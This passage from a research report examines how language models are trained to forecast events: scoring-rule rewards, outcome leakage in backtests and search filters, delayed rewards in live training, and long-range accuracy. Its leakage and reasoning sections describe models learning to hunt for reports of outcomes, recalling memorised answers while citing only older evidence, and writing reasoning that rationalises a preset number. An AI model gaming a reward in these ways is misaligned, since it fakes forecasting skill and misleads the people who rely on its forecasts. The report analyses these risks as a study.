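The log score's harsher penalty for confident mistakes also widens the gaps between rollouts' rewards. Suppose two rollouts forecast 90% and 99%, and the event doesn't happen. Their rewards differ by 0.17 under the Brier score and by 2.30 under the log score. If they instead forecast 50% and 60% and the event happens, the gaps are 0.09 and 0.18. The first gap is about twice as large as the second under the Brier score, and about thirteen times as large under the log score.

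The log reward therefore makes the model more cautious about giving near-certain forecasts. It can also make training erratic, because one surprising outcome may outweigh many ordinary ones in the same batch.

The log score has no lower limit, so trainers impose one, and their method affects whether a model can gain by exaggerating. Ye and colleagues treat any probability below 0.1% for the actual outcome as 0.1%. The resulting score is no longer proper. If an event has a 0.05% chance, reporting 0% scores the same as reporting 0.05% when the event happens and slightly better when it doesn't. The average gain is only about 0.0005, so the effect is negligible for most questions. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* instead clips the forecast to between 0.1% and 99.9% before scoring it. Reports of 0% and 0.05% then earn the same reward whatever happens, so the model gains nothing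 by exaggerating.

With these limits, both rewards work. In Ye and colleagues' runs without the division, the model trained on the Brier score did slightly better than the one trained on the log score, even when judged by the log score (−1.515 against −1.542). They ran each version only once, so the difference may be due to chance.

### Five scoring rules compared

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, from August 2026, makes a broader comparison. Each run trains gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 yes-or-no questions from the news, with eight rollouts per question and 200 training steps. The runs differ only in the reward, and none uses the division.

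Besides the Brier and log scores, the study tests three other strictly proper rules. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by $\sqrt{q^2 + (1-q)^2}$. The two beta scores give errors different weights along the probability scale. Beta(2,8) puts more weight on errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) concentrates almost all of it around 50%. These are the results on 965 held-out questions:

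| Reward | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | AUC-ROC | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| None (untrained) | 0.1861 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

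All five rewards significantly improved the Brier score. The models also did better than the 0.204 they would have scored by always forecasting 28.5%, the share of held-out questions in which the event happened.

The order of the first four rows means little. The study repeated the log and Brier runs with three random seeds each, and the best and worst log runs differed by 0.0032 in Brier score, as much as the four rewards differ in the table. Averaged over the three seeds, the log-trained models had the better Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662), which reverses the order in the table. The Brier reward's lead in AUC-ROC also disappeared, with both averaging 0.7395. The choice between these two rewards therefore made no clear difference, though training raised AUC-ROC above the untrained model's in all six runs.

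Calibration is the best argument for the log reward. Its average calibration error over three seeds was 0.043, compared with 0.066 for the Brier reward, although the worst log run was slightly worse than the best Brier run.

The study also uses a statistical model to divide the forecasting errors into bias, missing information and random noise. It estimates that log-trained models have less bias and noise, while Brier-trained models use more of the available information. This could matter when combining several forecasts, because averaging removes noise but can't add information. In the main runs, taking the median of five forecasts improved the Brier-trained model's score from 0.1648 to 0.1610 and the log-trained model's from 0.1653 to 0.1627.

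Beta(8,8) did worst, probably because it barely penalizes small errors on unlikely events. When the true chance is 10%, the expected penalty for a small error is less than a thousandth of the penalty for the same error at 50%. Rollouts that forecast 5% and 15% get almost the same reward, so the model learns little from the unlikely events that make up much of the dataset. A strictly proper rule can still give too weak a signal on most of the questions. Beta(8,8) might have done better if its settings had been tuned separately, since the study used the same learning rate and other settings for all five rewards.

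### Open-ended answers and "Unknown"

Chandak and colleagues trained on open-ended questions, where the model gives an answer and its confidence $q$. They tried three rewards: accuracy (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), their version of the Brier score, and the sum of the two.

When the reward depends only on accuracy, the model's stated confidence has no effect on it, so training does not encourage honest confidence. After this training, the model's average Brier reward was below zero, so always stating zero confidence would have scored higher.

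The Brier reward alone made the model's stated confidence meaningful but discouraged guessing. If the model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right and it reports that confidence, its expected reward is 0.01, the square of that chance. Answering "Unknown" with zero confidence earns 0, which is almost as much. The trained model gave such answers in about 40% of samples. This also slowed learning, because a model that never names a candidate can't learn which candidates are good.

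Adding accuracy to the reward raises the expected reward for the 10% guess from 0.01 to 0.11. If one rollout in a group guesses correctly at 10% confidence and the others guess wrongly at the same confidence, the difference between its reward and theirs grows from 0.20 to 1.20. With the combined reward, the model answered "Unknown" in only about 4% of samples. Accuracy was higher than with the Brier reward alone, and the Brier score on the validation questions was equally good.

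The added term doesn't depend on $q$, so it doesn't encourage overconfidence. For any given answer, the best confidence to report is still the honest one. But the term also gives lucky guesses a much larger advantage, so the combined reward reinforces them more strongly.

### Answers the program cannot read

Sometimes a rollout ends without a probability, or with one that the scoring program can't read, and the program still has to assign a reward. Zero would be a bad choice with Brier or log rewards, because zero is a perfect score and the model would learn to leave its answers unfinished.

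Unusable answers usually get a score at least as bad as that of the worst valid forecast. The five-rule comparison uses −1 for Brier rewards and −8 for log rewards. AlphaBet gives unusable answers the worst forecasting score and subtracts up to one further point for bad formatting. It also penalizes calls to nonexistent tools. Ye and colleagues prove that these extra penalties don't change which forecasts are best, as long as the model can follow the format.

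A large penalty still affects the other rollouts through the group average. Suppose seven of eight rollouts earn log rewards of about −0.7 and the eighth is unreadable and gets −8. The average falls to about −1.6, and all seven valid rollouts get an advantage of about 0.9, whether their forecasts were good or bad. With Brier rewards of −0.25 and a penalty of −1, the advantage is only 0.09. This hardly mattered in the five-rule comparison, because no trained model gave unreadable answers more than 0.27% of the time.

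### Right forecasts from bad reasoning

A single outcome can reward a mistake. Suppose one rollout mistakes a report of a test run for one of the public opening and gives the tram line a 90% chance of opening on time. Another correctly notes that the line still lacks a safety certificate and gives it 30%. If the inspectors work unusually fast and the line does open on time, the update makes the misreading more likely and the careful reading less likely.

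In the position paper *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that training on forecasts is especially likely, compared with training in other fields, to reward a model for unsound reasoning. A model that reasons badly about a hard mathematics problem rarely reaches the right answer, but it can often answer a yes-or-no forecasting question correctly. They suggest also rewarding consistent reasoning or correct answers to related questions.

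Another risk is that the reasoning only rationalises the forecast. A model may tend to give new infrastructure projects a 25% chance of opening on time, and then write whatever arguments support that number. The scoring program scores only the 25%, so the model gets the same reward as it would if the arguments had led to the forecast.

The evidence that this happens in trained forecasters is indirect. Bereket and Leskovec warn that their gene model's calibrated predictions don't necessarily reflect rigorous reasoning about uncertainty in its text. In their artificial experiment, a model that wrote no reasoning was almost perfectly calibrated, which supports the warning. In the five-rule comparison, the model trained on the spherical score wrote a third as much as the one trained on the Brier score and scored only 0.003 worse. This shows that a good score is weak evidence for the quality of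 the text before the forecast, but not that the longer reasoning was a rationalisation.

### Drift towards 0% and 100%

Forecasts can also become extreme without the division by the standard deviation. Lee and colleagues warn that forecasts may become extreme after enough passes over the same training questions, and they cite the 2025 Polymarket study by Turtel and colleagues. Ye and colleagues list that study among those that left out the division, so the division may not be the cause.

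Training on the same questions repeatedly could by itself make a model overconfident. A proper score favours a forecast of 70% for events with a 70% chance because, among many such events, about three in ten don't happen. But a repeated question has the same outcome every time. If a question asks whether a tram line will open, and it did open, the best-scoring answer is 100% on every pass, whatever the chance was beforehand. A model that can recognise individual questions can learn to give these extreme answers, and may then give them to new questions too.

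Lee and colleagues treat forecasts near 0% or 100% as a likely sign that the model isn't searching and reasoning properly, and suggest stopping training early. This is too strict as a general rule. Such forecasts should be judged by whether they are well calibrated, and 99% may be a sensible forecast on the evening before a tram line is due to open, when the trams are on the tracks and tickets are on sale.

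Repetition doesn't always cause drift either. Bereket and Leskovec trained their gene model on the same roughly 6,000 questions up to 16 times. Without the division, its reward on validation questions was highest after the fifteenth pass, and it was still well calibrated on genes it hadn't seen in training. Turtel and colleagues, by contrast, found severe overfitting on the second pass through their Polymarket questions. The gene questions all have the same form and differ mainly in the gene names, so their individual outcomes may be harder to memorise than those of well-known news events.

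Trainers can detect this kind of drift by tracking calibration or a proper score, and not just accuracy, on a separate set of questions. The reward on the training questions can't reveal it, because that reward keeps rising as the model memorises outcomes.

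## Outcome leakage

Outcome leakage is any route by which information about the outcome reaches the forecaster before it answers. A model can recall the outcomes of training questions it has memorised, or get outcomes from web pages, search results or the wording of a question. Every backtest runs this risk, because the outcome already exists when the model makes its forecast. Suppose a tram line opened in August 2025, and a trainer asks a model for the forecast it would have made that January. If the model comes across a photograph of the opening ceremony, it can give the right answer without forecasting.

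### Outcomes in the model's memory

Developers state a knowledge cutoff to warn users that a model may be unreliable on later events, not to guarantee that it has no information about them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives a possible example from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff is October 2023. When asked when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, the model answered that it knew of no meeting. When the instructions gave its cutoff as November 2023, it answered that the two had met in San Francisco on 15 November. Paleka and colleagues don't count this as proof, because press reports in October had already discussed a November visit and the model could have guessed the date.

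Telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events doesn't work reliably. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *TEMPO*, asked two Qwen models about past events that both could have seen in training, and told them to use only information from before a given date. In one task, the models ranked five companies by their share returns over six months. In the newer model's answers, 12.7% of the claims offered as evidence came from after the date, and some stated the later share prices. The newer model scored 0.690 on a scale where random rankings average 0.5, but 0.497 on similar questions from after its knowledge cutoff. Memory may not explain the whole gap, since the earlier questions covered the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when returns may have been easier to rank.

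### Pages from after the forecast date

Forecasters that search the web usually rely on a date filter, a search-engine option that shows only pages from before a chosen day. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways later information gets past the filter.

The simplest form of leakage is a page updated after the cutoff. For a question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, with a cutoff in November 2021, Google returned a missile database first published in 2017, but its editors had kept adding launches through 2023. Google also returned a 2016 article whose text contained nothing new, but a list of related articles beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023.

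Some pages carry the wrong date. One page was marked as last updated in 2020, but its text mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023, which answered a question about whether NATO would gain another member before 2024. A program that checked the page's stated date after the search would still have accepted it.

Missing news can also reveal an outcome. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, Google returned a CNN timeline of the conflict that ran from 1951 to 2025 and listed no war. A reader could safely infer that there hadn't been one.

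Even when every page is old, the search engine's choice of pages may reflect later events, because Google ranks old pages with its current system. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got results about US politics, although the date became politically famous only with the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's Institute of Virology. A search for "Yamal" among pages from the first half of 2022 returned a fan-forum discussion of a 14-year-old footballer, who later became a star, in the top five results. Paleka and colleagues strongly suspect leakage in such cases but can't prove it, because nobody recorded how the same searches ranked pages at the time.

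### How often date filters fail

El Lahib and colleagues measured the problem in an audit published in February 2026. They took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus and set the cutoff for each at the day it opened. A language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries per question. The team ran these on Google and DuckDuckGo, using the date filters, and collected about 100 pages per question from each engine.

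The language model gpt-oss-120b then scored every page from 0 to 4, given the question, the correct answer, the cutoff date and the page's text. A score of 2 meant a weak hint from after the cutoff, 3 meant information that strongly suggested the answer or settled part of it, and 4 meant the answer itself. An inference from missing news could score at most 3.

| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
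| Questions | 393 | 389 |
| Pages collected | 38,879 | 34,454 |
| Pages with any later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least a weak hint | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| Questions with major later information | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with the answer itself | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Two people also rated 134 of the pages, and the model's score matched theirs 76% of the time, counting 0 and 1 as equal. Most disagreements were between neighbouring scores. The team used these pages while refining the model's instructions, so agreement on new pages may be lower.

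The last three rows count a question if even one of its roughly 100 pages leaked, so a forecaster that opened only five of them would often miss the leak. Leakage was less common for recent questions because their pages had less time to change. On Google, 46% of pages for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

To measure how leaked pages affect forecasting scores, El Lahib and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes-or-no questions that opened in 2025, after its knowledge cutoff. Its Brier score was 0.244 with no pages and 0.242 with only the clean pages, about 74 per question. With only the pages that scored 3 or 4, about five per question, its Brier score fell to 0.108 (0.10 in the abstract).

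That drop was measured on questions chosen because the answer had leaked, so it isn't the average effect on a backtest. If a forecaster gained as much on 41% of questions and nothing on the rest, its average Brier score would improve by about 0.055. This may be too high, since a real forecaster would see leaked and clean pages mixed together. But it is similar in size to the gains from training in the two studies by Turtel and colleagues, which were between 0.025 and 0.068.

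### Questions that reveal their own answers

A backtest can leak the outcome even if the model cannot search for it. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher used the question in a backtest in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so by 2025 the question could have resolved only as "no". A model can infer this from the date of the test and the fact that all the questions have resolved, without any information about her health.

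Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset, and at least 10% of those in another dataset, PROPHET, had resolved early in this way. One question from the first dataset was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could have resolved by 2024 only if the answer was "yes".

Questions written after the event can reveal even more about the outcome. Newspapers report what happened far more often than what didn't, so a question generated from a news report tends to have the answer "yes", and its details may give that answer away. One generated question, which nobody would have asked beforehand, was whether someone would find a body inside a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in the dataset it came from are similarly overspecific,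 though they call this judgment subjective.

They also measured how much the wording reveals by training DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, to answer such questions without any news. It got up to 80% of the dataset's four-choice questions right, compared with 25% for guessing. When they generated new questions with a better model and better instructions, DeBERTa still got 55% right. On yes-or-no questions written by people, it got 55% right for Metaculus and 59% for Manifold, compared with 50% for guessing.

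The absence of a question can also reveal information about outcomes. If a company closes early in 2025, journalists soon stop writing about it, and a program that generates questions from the news is unlikely to produce one about the company's revenue that autumn. A model trained on such questions could learn that any company it is asked about is still in business.

### Why leakage does more harm in training

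Leakage in a test inflates the model's score. Researchers who find the leak can remove the affected questions and recalculate the score. If all the models in a comparison benefit equally, their ranking may still be right despite the leak. Leakage in training is harder to fix because it changes the model itself, and removing the questions afterwards doesn't undo the change.

Suppose the model runs its own searches. On the tram question, three of four rollouts find only old reports and forecast 60%. The fourth searches for "tram opening ceremony", finds a page that the operator has since updated, and forecasts 99%. If the line opened on time, the log scores are −0.51 for the first three and −0.01 for the fourth. The advantages are −0.13 and 0.38, so the update makes the search for the ceremony more likely and the careful 60% forecasts less likely.

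An honest forecaster sometimes loses to a lucky guess, but luck averages out over many questions. A leak gives a consistent advantage, because a page that reports the outcome lets the fourth rollout score near-perfectly whether or not the line opened. Changing the scoring rule wouldn't help, since 99% is an accurate forecast for anyone who has read the page. The model therefore learns to search for reports of the outcome and to trust whatever looks like one. Even rare leaks could matter, because a model can become much better at finding them than it would be if it opened pages at random.

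No such report exists for an open question, so this skill is useless there. It may also do harm if the model mistakes an announcement of a planned opening for a report that the line has opened. The trainers may not notice, because scores on validation questions built the same way will rise with the training reward.

This argument rests mainly on how the training works. The closest evidence comes from Chandak and colleagues, whose model became worse at forecasting after training on 30,000 unfiltered questions, many of which contained their own answers. No comparable experiment has trained a model on search results that leak answers and then tested it on unresolved questions. The damage should depend on how common the leaks are and whether the model controls its own searches. A model that receives a fixed set of articles can't learn to search for leaks, but it can still learn to trust what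 it reads too much.

One training question can also reveal the answer to another. The result of a general election, for example, shows who won the winning party's primary, so a model trained on the election question first has already been given the answer to a question about the primary. Sorting the questions by date prevents this, but Paleka and colleagues point out that the model has then always been trained on events up to shortly before each question, so it practises only short-range forecasting.

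### What archives and filters leave behind

Searching a frozen archive instead of the live web protects best against leakage when the pages were saved before the outcome, because they can't contain later edits. An archive assembled afterwards and filtered by stated publication date would still include the page about Finland.

Ranking can still leak the outcome if a modern search engine chooses among the saved pages. El Lahib and colleagues describe a benchmark by the company FutureSearch that returns only stored pages but orders them by a live Google search. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking pages by simple word counts or with an older model, though they accept that this may find much worse evidence. An archive also contains only the pages someone saved, and it doesn't stop the forecaster from remembering the outcome.

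Wikipedia is an unusually well-dated archive because it stores the time of every revision. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) gave models a tool that returns the latest version of an article from before the forecast date. The models he trained on outcomes with this tool ended up answering 50% to every question. Levy blames noisy rewards, and he later acknowledged that he had used division by the standard deviation, which damages calibration. We therefore can't conclude much from this result about whether Wikipedia provides enough evidence.

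A content filter allows searches of the live web but removes results that may reveal the outcome. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tests one on 300 questions that resolved between March and September 2026. Its search tool returns only results dated at least a day before the recorded resolution. A second language model then reads each result and drops it if it mentions anything tied to a later date. This model is given neither the question nor the answer, so it can't favour evidence that supports the correct answer.

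Ma and colleagues then checked a random 10,000 of the results that the filter had kept. Another model flagged 137 of them (1.37%) for stating facts from after the cutoff. People confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in 1,000 of the results that the model had passed. The model could still have missed leaks in about 0.3% of the results it passed, so the true leak rate could be nearer 1.7%.

This rate is per result, and a forecaster reads several. In a comparison of four models, the filter left six to eight results per attempt. If leaks were spread at random, 8–10% of attempts would include at least one leak. The share of forecasts that leakage improves is probably lower, because leaks are likely to cluster on certain questions, and many later facts don't reveal the answer.

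In the same comparison, the model GLM-5 scored 45.5 on a 100-point scale without search, 56.1 with both filters and 72.5 with the date filter alone. Removing the content filter raised the scores of all four models by 12.7 to 16.4 points, more than the 11 points separating the best from the worst of the 27 model configurations in the main benchmark.

Those extra points aren't all leakage. The filter kept only 40–43% of results, and it also removes harmless ones, such as a timetable published in advance or someone else's forecast. In one case it discarded a page from September 2025 because it wrongly judged the page to be later than an April 2026 cutoff. Paleka and colleagues point out that filtering can also make a question too easy. If an article originally predicted the wrong outcome and its author later corrected it, the filter removes the whole page, including the misleading version that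 a forecaster would have read at the time.

*Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026), which introduced BLF, adds two barriers to the date filter and the language model that checks the results. The system cuts off data series at the forecast date and blocks the websites used to resolve the questions. Murphy's audit found a leakage rate of about 1.5% with all four barriers in place. Ma and colleagues note that this audit relied on language models alone.

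None of these barriers affects what the forecaster learned in training. The safest rule is to use only events from after the model's release, as Ye and colleagues did with AlphaBet. Zhang and Stadie instead train models not to use later knowledge. Their reward counts accuracy only when no rollout in a group cites a fact from after the forecast date. Otherwise, it rewards the group only for citing fewer such facts. This training reduced the share of leaked claims from 2.1–12.7% with instructions alone to 0.6–3.7%.

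But this penalty covers only the evidence a model cites. A model could recall which share rose and cite only older facts that support the right answer. The accuracy stage would reward this, because the model may have memorized the outcomes of its training questions. After training, the models still scored 14–45% higher on past events than untrained models did on events after their cutoffs. Zhang and Stadie take this as evidence of genuine prediction, but hidden recall could produce the same result.

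### Cleaner questions and open questions

Two rules prevent most leakage through the questions. The first is to include a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. A test run in 2026 could include "Will the tram line open before September 2025?" but not "Will it open before 2030?", because a "no" could not yet be confirmed. The second is to write the question using only text from before the forecast date, as Turtel and colleagues do in *Future-as-Label*.

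Selecting questions later can reintroduce bias. When an event doesn't happen, there is often no article confirming its absence. Discarding questions that a resolver can't settle confidently, as Turtel and colleagues do, could therefore remove more "no" answers than "yes" answers. A model that writes the questions may also choose subjects based on later events in its training data. A test like the one with DeBERTa could detect some of this bias by checking whether a model can predict the answers from the wording alone.

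Open questions avoid almost all these problems. If the tram line is still under construction when the model answers, no updated page or memory can contain the outcome. However, the model can't be rewarded until the outcome is known.

Even then, the answer can leak if the event ends before its recorded resolution date. Ma and colleagues describe a question about the top three drivers in the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix, with a recorded resolution date of 8 June. Their cutoff therefore allowed pages from 7 June, and a report from that day named all three. One version of GPT-5.3 Codex found the report and answered correctly in all three attempts, while another didn't search and got no credit in any. A live test that accepted forecasts until the recorded date would have had the same leak.

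### Market odds as evidence

Market prices from before the forecast date are legitimate evidence, because human forecasters use them too and they can't contain an outcome that hasn't happened yet. An old web page that updates its odds automatically may, however, show a price from after the forecast date, which is a leak.

Using market prices makes some comparisons circular, because a model that copies the market will match human forecasters without any forecasting skill of its own. Paleka and colleagues therefore propose giving models the price openly and measuring how much they improve on it. Murphy does this with BLF. On 200 market questions, BLF scored 83.8 and the price alone scored 81.5, on a scale where answering 50% every time scores 50, but the difference was not statistically significant. Across all questions, BLF had a significant lead over the simple baseline, which came mostly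 from questions without a market, where the baseline had only base rates.

Measuring improvement in this way works for a test, but it has no effect as a training reward. If a trainer subtracts the market's score on a question from every rollout's reward, that score cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average. To train a model to forecast without a market, the trainer has to hide the price or choose questions that have none. This matters for advice because there are no market odds on the café's second shop.

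When the training target is a market price, a price in the model's input gives away the answer, even if it dates from before the event. Levy's most successful models were rewarded for matching current Polymarket prices, using news summaries written by another model. In a note added in October 2026, Levy reports that one of the 1,024 summaries contained the exact price and seven contained something close. Four of these eight were in the set used for the main results.

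Levy calculates that the four leaks could change the average score by at most 0.039 over all 512 questions. However, the comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet used only the last 128 questions, and if all four leaks were among those, the limit would be 0.156. That is still less than the trained models' lead of 0.2 to 0.3, and Claude saw the same summaries.

One of Levy's examples looks like a worse leak. The market was on whether the ceasefire between Israel and Iran would break by 11 July 2025, and the summary dates from 6 October. Levy replies that the target was the market price that day, so the model had no information from after its forecast. That is correct, but the deadline had already passed, so the model's task was to establish a fact. The model answered 100% when the market price was 0.6%, because the summary contained the wrong conclusion that the ceasefire had broken under the market's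 rules.

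## How long outcomes take and what the delay costs

Training on open questions means waiting for them to resolve, which takes about a year for the tram line. Backtesting avoids the wait, but its longest possible forecast horizon is the time since the model's knowledge cutoff.

### The longest horizon in a backtest

For current frontier models, that limit is roughly two years. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) tests five models on questions that close on or after 1 September 2026, at least 19 months after the models' latest stated cutoff. Paleka and colleagues warn that stated cutoffs can be a few months too early, so counting from a model's release date is safer. Counting that way allowed horizons of up to 15 months for GLM-4.5-Air by late October 2026.

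The longer a question runs, the fewer start dates fit in this window. In a 20-month window, a one-month question can start anywhere in the first 19 months, but an 18-month question must start in the first two. Long questions also have less varied outcomes because they all depend on the same stretch of history. The window contains twenty separate one-month periods but only one 18-month period. Lee and colleagues warn that a model trained on a limited period picks up that period's biases and may, for example, forecast badly in an economic downturn.

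A trainer can test longer-range forecasts with an older model because more time has passed since its training cutoff. If the cutoff was in late 2023, the trainer could test three-year forecasts by late 2026. But the model would know less about recent events and would probably reason less well than a current one.

### Waiting for rewards in live training

In each cycle of live training, the model answers open questions, the trainer waits for the outcomes, and the training program updates the weights. A cycle therefore takes at least as long as the questions take to resolve. One-day questions allow about 365 cycles a year, 90-day questions four, and one-year questions one.

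Asking more questions raises the number of outcomes per day but doesn't shorten the wait for each one. A trainer who asks 500 new 90-day questions every day gets no outcomes for the first 90 days if none of the questions resolves early. After that, 500 outcomes arrive daily and the trainer can update the model every day, but each reward applies to an answer that is 90 days old. If an update in January teaches the model to check for safety certificates before forecasting tram openings, the first evidence of whether this helps arrives in April.

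By then, the model may no longer write the kind of answer that earns the reward. The update rule for GRPO assumes that the rollouts come from the model being trained. If they come from an older version, the exact correction is to multiply each rollout's advantage by

$$\rho_i = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(o_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i)},$$

the probability that the current version would write rollout $o_i$, divided by the probability that the old version would. For long texts, this ratio quickly becomes extreme. If the current version gives each of 1,000 tokens just 1% less probability than the old one did, the ratio is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004, and the rollout has almost no effect. GRPO normally applies the correction to each token separately and limits how much it can change the update. This works well when the two versions are similar, but the approximation gets worse as they diverge.

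Alternatively, the trainer can save the evidence available on the forecast date and, once the question resolves, have the current model answer it again. This replaces the old rollouts with new ones, but it is a form of backtesting, and the model can search only the saved pages.

### FutureWorld's daily cycle

*FutureWorld*, published in April 2026, keeps the wait short by asking questions that should resolve the next day. Its system collects upcoming events from 72 websites and uses templates to turn them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be between 84 and 85°F. A language model removes questions that nobody could check objectively, that don't concern a meaningful outcome, or that are unsafe to publish. On average, about 2,047 questions a day remain. The system then balances the mix of subjects, drops similar questions and keeps 500.

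At 20:00, the model being trained makes four attempts at each question, with at least one web search in each, and the system stores the rollouts. At 20:30 the next day, programs written for the individual websites look up the outcomes. The system then gives each stored rollout a Brier reward and uses GRPO to update the model.

Even these rewards are slightly late. On this schedule, the model answers each evening's questions half an hour before the previous evening's outcomes arrive, so it is updated once before its new answers are rewarded. One update probably makes little difference, but with a 90-day horizon and daily updates, the answers would be about 90 updates old by the time they were rewarded.

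*FutureWorld* trained three small open-weight models, with about 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters, for eight days. All the daily versions, including the untrained ones, then answered the same 500 questions on a single day. Accuracy generally rose over the eight days, and the Brier score and calibration error improved, but the paper reports these results only in charts. The models also improved on a separate benchmark that included multiple-choice and numerical questions, and in some cases they beat GPT-5.4 equipped with web search. That comparison covered five days, with at most 50 questions a day.

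These results show that a model can learn from delayed rewards, but they are weaker evidence that it learned much about forecasting. *FutureWorld* doesn't compare the models with a constant forecast, and a question about a two-degree temperature range will usually resolve "no", so learning the base rate could explain part of the gain. The models could also find betting odds in their searches, because the system doesn't block prediction markets. *FutureWorld* doesn't include a comparison with the same models trained by backtesting, so the advantage of live questions is unmeasured.

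The improvement in calibration is slightly surprising because *FutureWorld* cites the original version of GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation. If the experiment kept that division, eight days may have been too short for it to harm calibration much.

Over five days of observation, an average of 35.65% of questions had no retrievable answer at the scheduled time, because a website hadn't published the result or the event had been postponed or cancelled. The system discards these questions without checking again, so they never produce a reward. At that rate, it loses about 178 of a day's 500 questions, along with the computing time used for 713 rollouts. The benchmark waits an extra day for answers, which lets more questions resolve. Training could do the same, but each cycle would take longer.

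### The bias from early resolutions

Leaving out unresolved questions does more harm when the deadlines are far away. Suppose a trainer asks 100 questions like "Will this happen within a year?" Twenty of the events happen, spread evenly over the year. After three months, five questions have resolved, all of them "yes". The other 95 are still open, because a "no" can't be confirmed until the year ends. A model rewarded only on the resolved questions would do best by answering 100% every time.

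Waiting a little longer doesn't help, because after nine months the trainer has 15 outcomes, all still "yes". The 80 "no" answers arrive together at the end of the year, when the share of "yes" answers falls from 100% to 20%. Other questions have the opposite bias. For example, "Will the ceasefire hold until December?" can resolve early only as "no".

Asking new questions continuously eventually corrects the overall share of "yes" answers, provided training runs past the first deadline. If the trainer asks 100 such questions every month, all the rewards in the first year come from "yes" answers. After that, each month brings about 20 "yes" answers from questions asked at various times over the past year and 80 "no" answers from the group that has just reached its deadline.

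The simplest remedy is to hold back every reward until the question's deadline, even if the event happens on the second day. The trainer then waits the full year for any reward. Asking whether each event will happen within three months gives an unbiased set of 5 "yes" and 95 "no" answers much sooner, but the model learns to answer a different question.

### From weeks to years

Published training sets mostly use horizons of days or weeks:

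| Training set | Horizon |
|---|---|
| *FutureWorld* | One day |
| Turtel and colleagues, *Future-as-Label* | Days to several weeks |
| *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* | 7 to 90 days |
| Chandak and colleagues | At least a month between the supplied news and the resolution |

No upper limit in the table exceeds 90 days. The café owner's lease may run for years, so these models would be useful to him only if skill at short-term forecasts carries over to long-term ones.

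In principle, a model can build a long forecast from short ones. If an event has a chance $f$ of happening in each period, and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in $T$ periods is

$$1-(1-f)^T.$$

A short-horizon reward hardly penalizes errors that become large over many periods. Suppose an event has a 0.5% chance of happening in any three months, and the model forecasts 1%. Its expected Brier score is worse by only 0.005 squared, or 0.000025, which is too small to notice in training. Over ten years, or 40 such periods, the true chance is about 18%, and the model's forecasts imply 33%. The penalty for that error is 0.022, nearly 900 times as large.

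Long-range forecasts also depend on different evidence from short-range ones. A month before a tram line is due to open, the forecaster can check whether it has a safety certificate. Five years before, no certificate exists yet, so the forecaster needs to know how often such projects run late and why. The general caution that models learn from outcome rewards might carry over to long-range forecasts, but skill at reading the latest news probably matters less for them.

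### What is known about forecasts over decades

Many old long-range forecasts are too vague to judge, according to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. Even precise ones can become impossible to check, for example because nobody reliably measures the variable any more. The same could happen to a ten-year question that a trainer writes today.

Astral Codex Ten calls one study of 25-year forecasts the "lone bright spot" in this field. In that study, *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the probabilities that people had given in 1988 and 1997 for various events happening within 5, 10 and 25 years. In both years, participants forecast which countries would openly declare that they had nuclear weapons. In 1997, they also forecast changes to national borders,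 including successful secessions.

Thirteen people took part in the nuclear forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Specialists in nuclear weapons were more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the other participants, who were well educated but specialised in other fields. On borders, specialists did no better than the others (0.097 against 0.092; the difference was not significant).

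Errors grew with the horizon, by about 0.002 a year on nuclear questions and 0.005 on borders. Errors can grow without any loss of skill, because more events happen in 25 years than in five, which leaves even a good forecaster more uncertain. One of the 42 nuclear questions resolved "yes" within five years, and five did within 25. A forecaster who knew these shares in advance and gave the matching share as the probability for every question would have had an error of 0.023 at five years and 0.105 at 25. The specialists' errors were about 0.02 and 0.05, so their advantage over this constant forecast was much larger at 25 years.

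This may be because the specialists knew which countries were likely to build a bomb but not when. A longer deadline makes the exact timing less important. The border forecasts showed less of this advantage. Nine of those 40 questions resolved "yes" within 25 years, so a constant forecast would have scored 0.174. The participants scored about 0.15.

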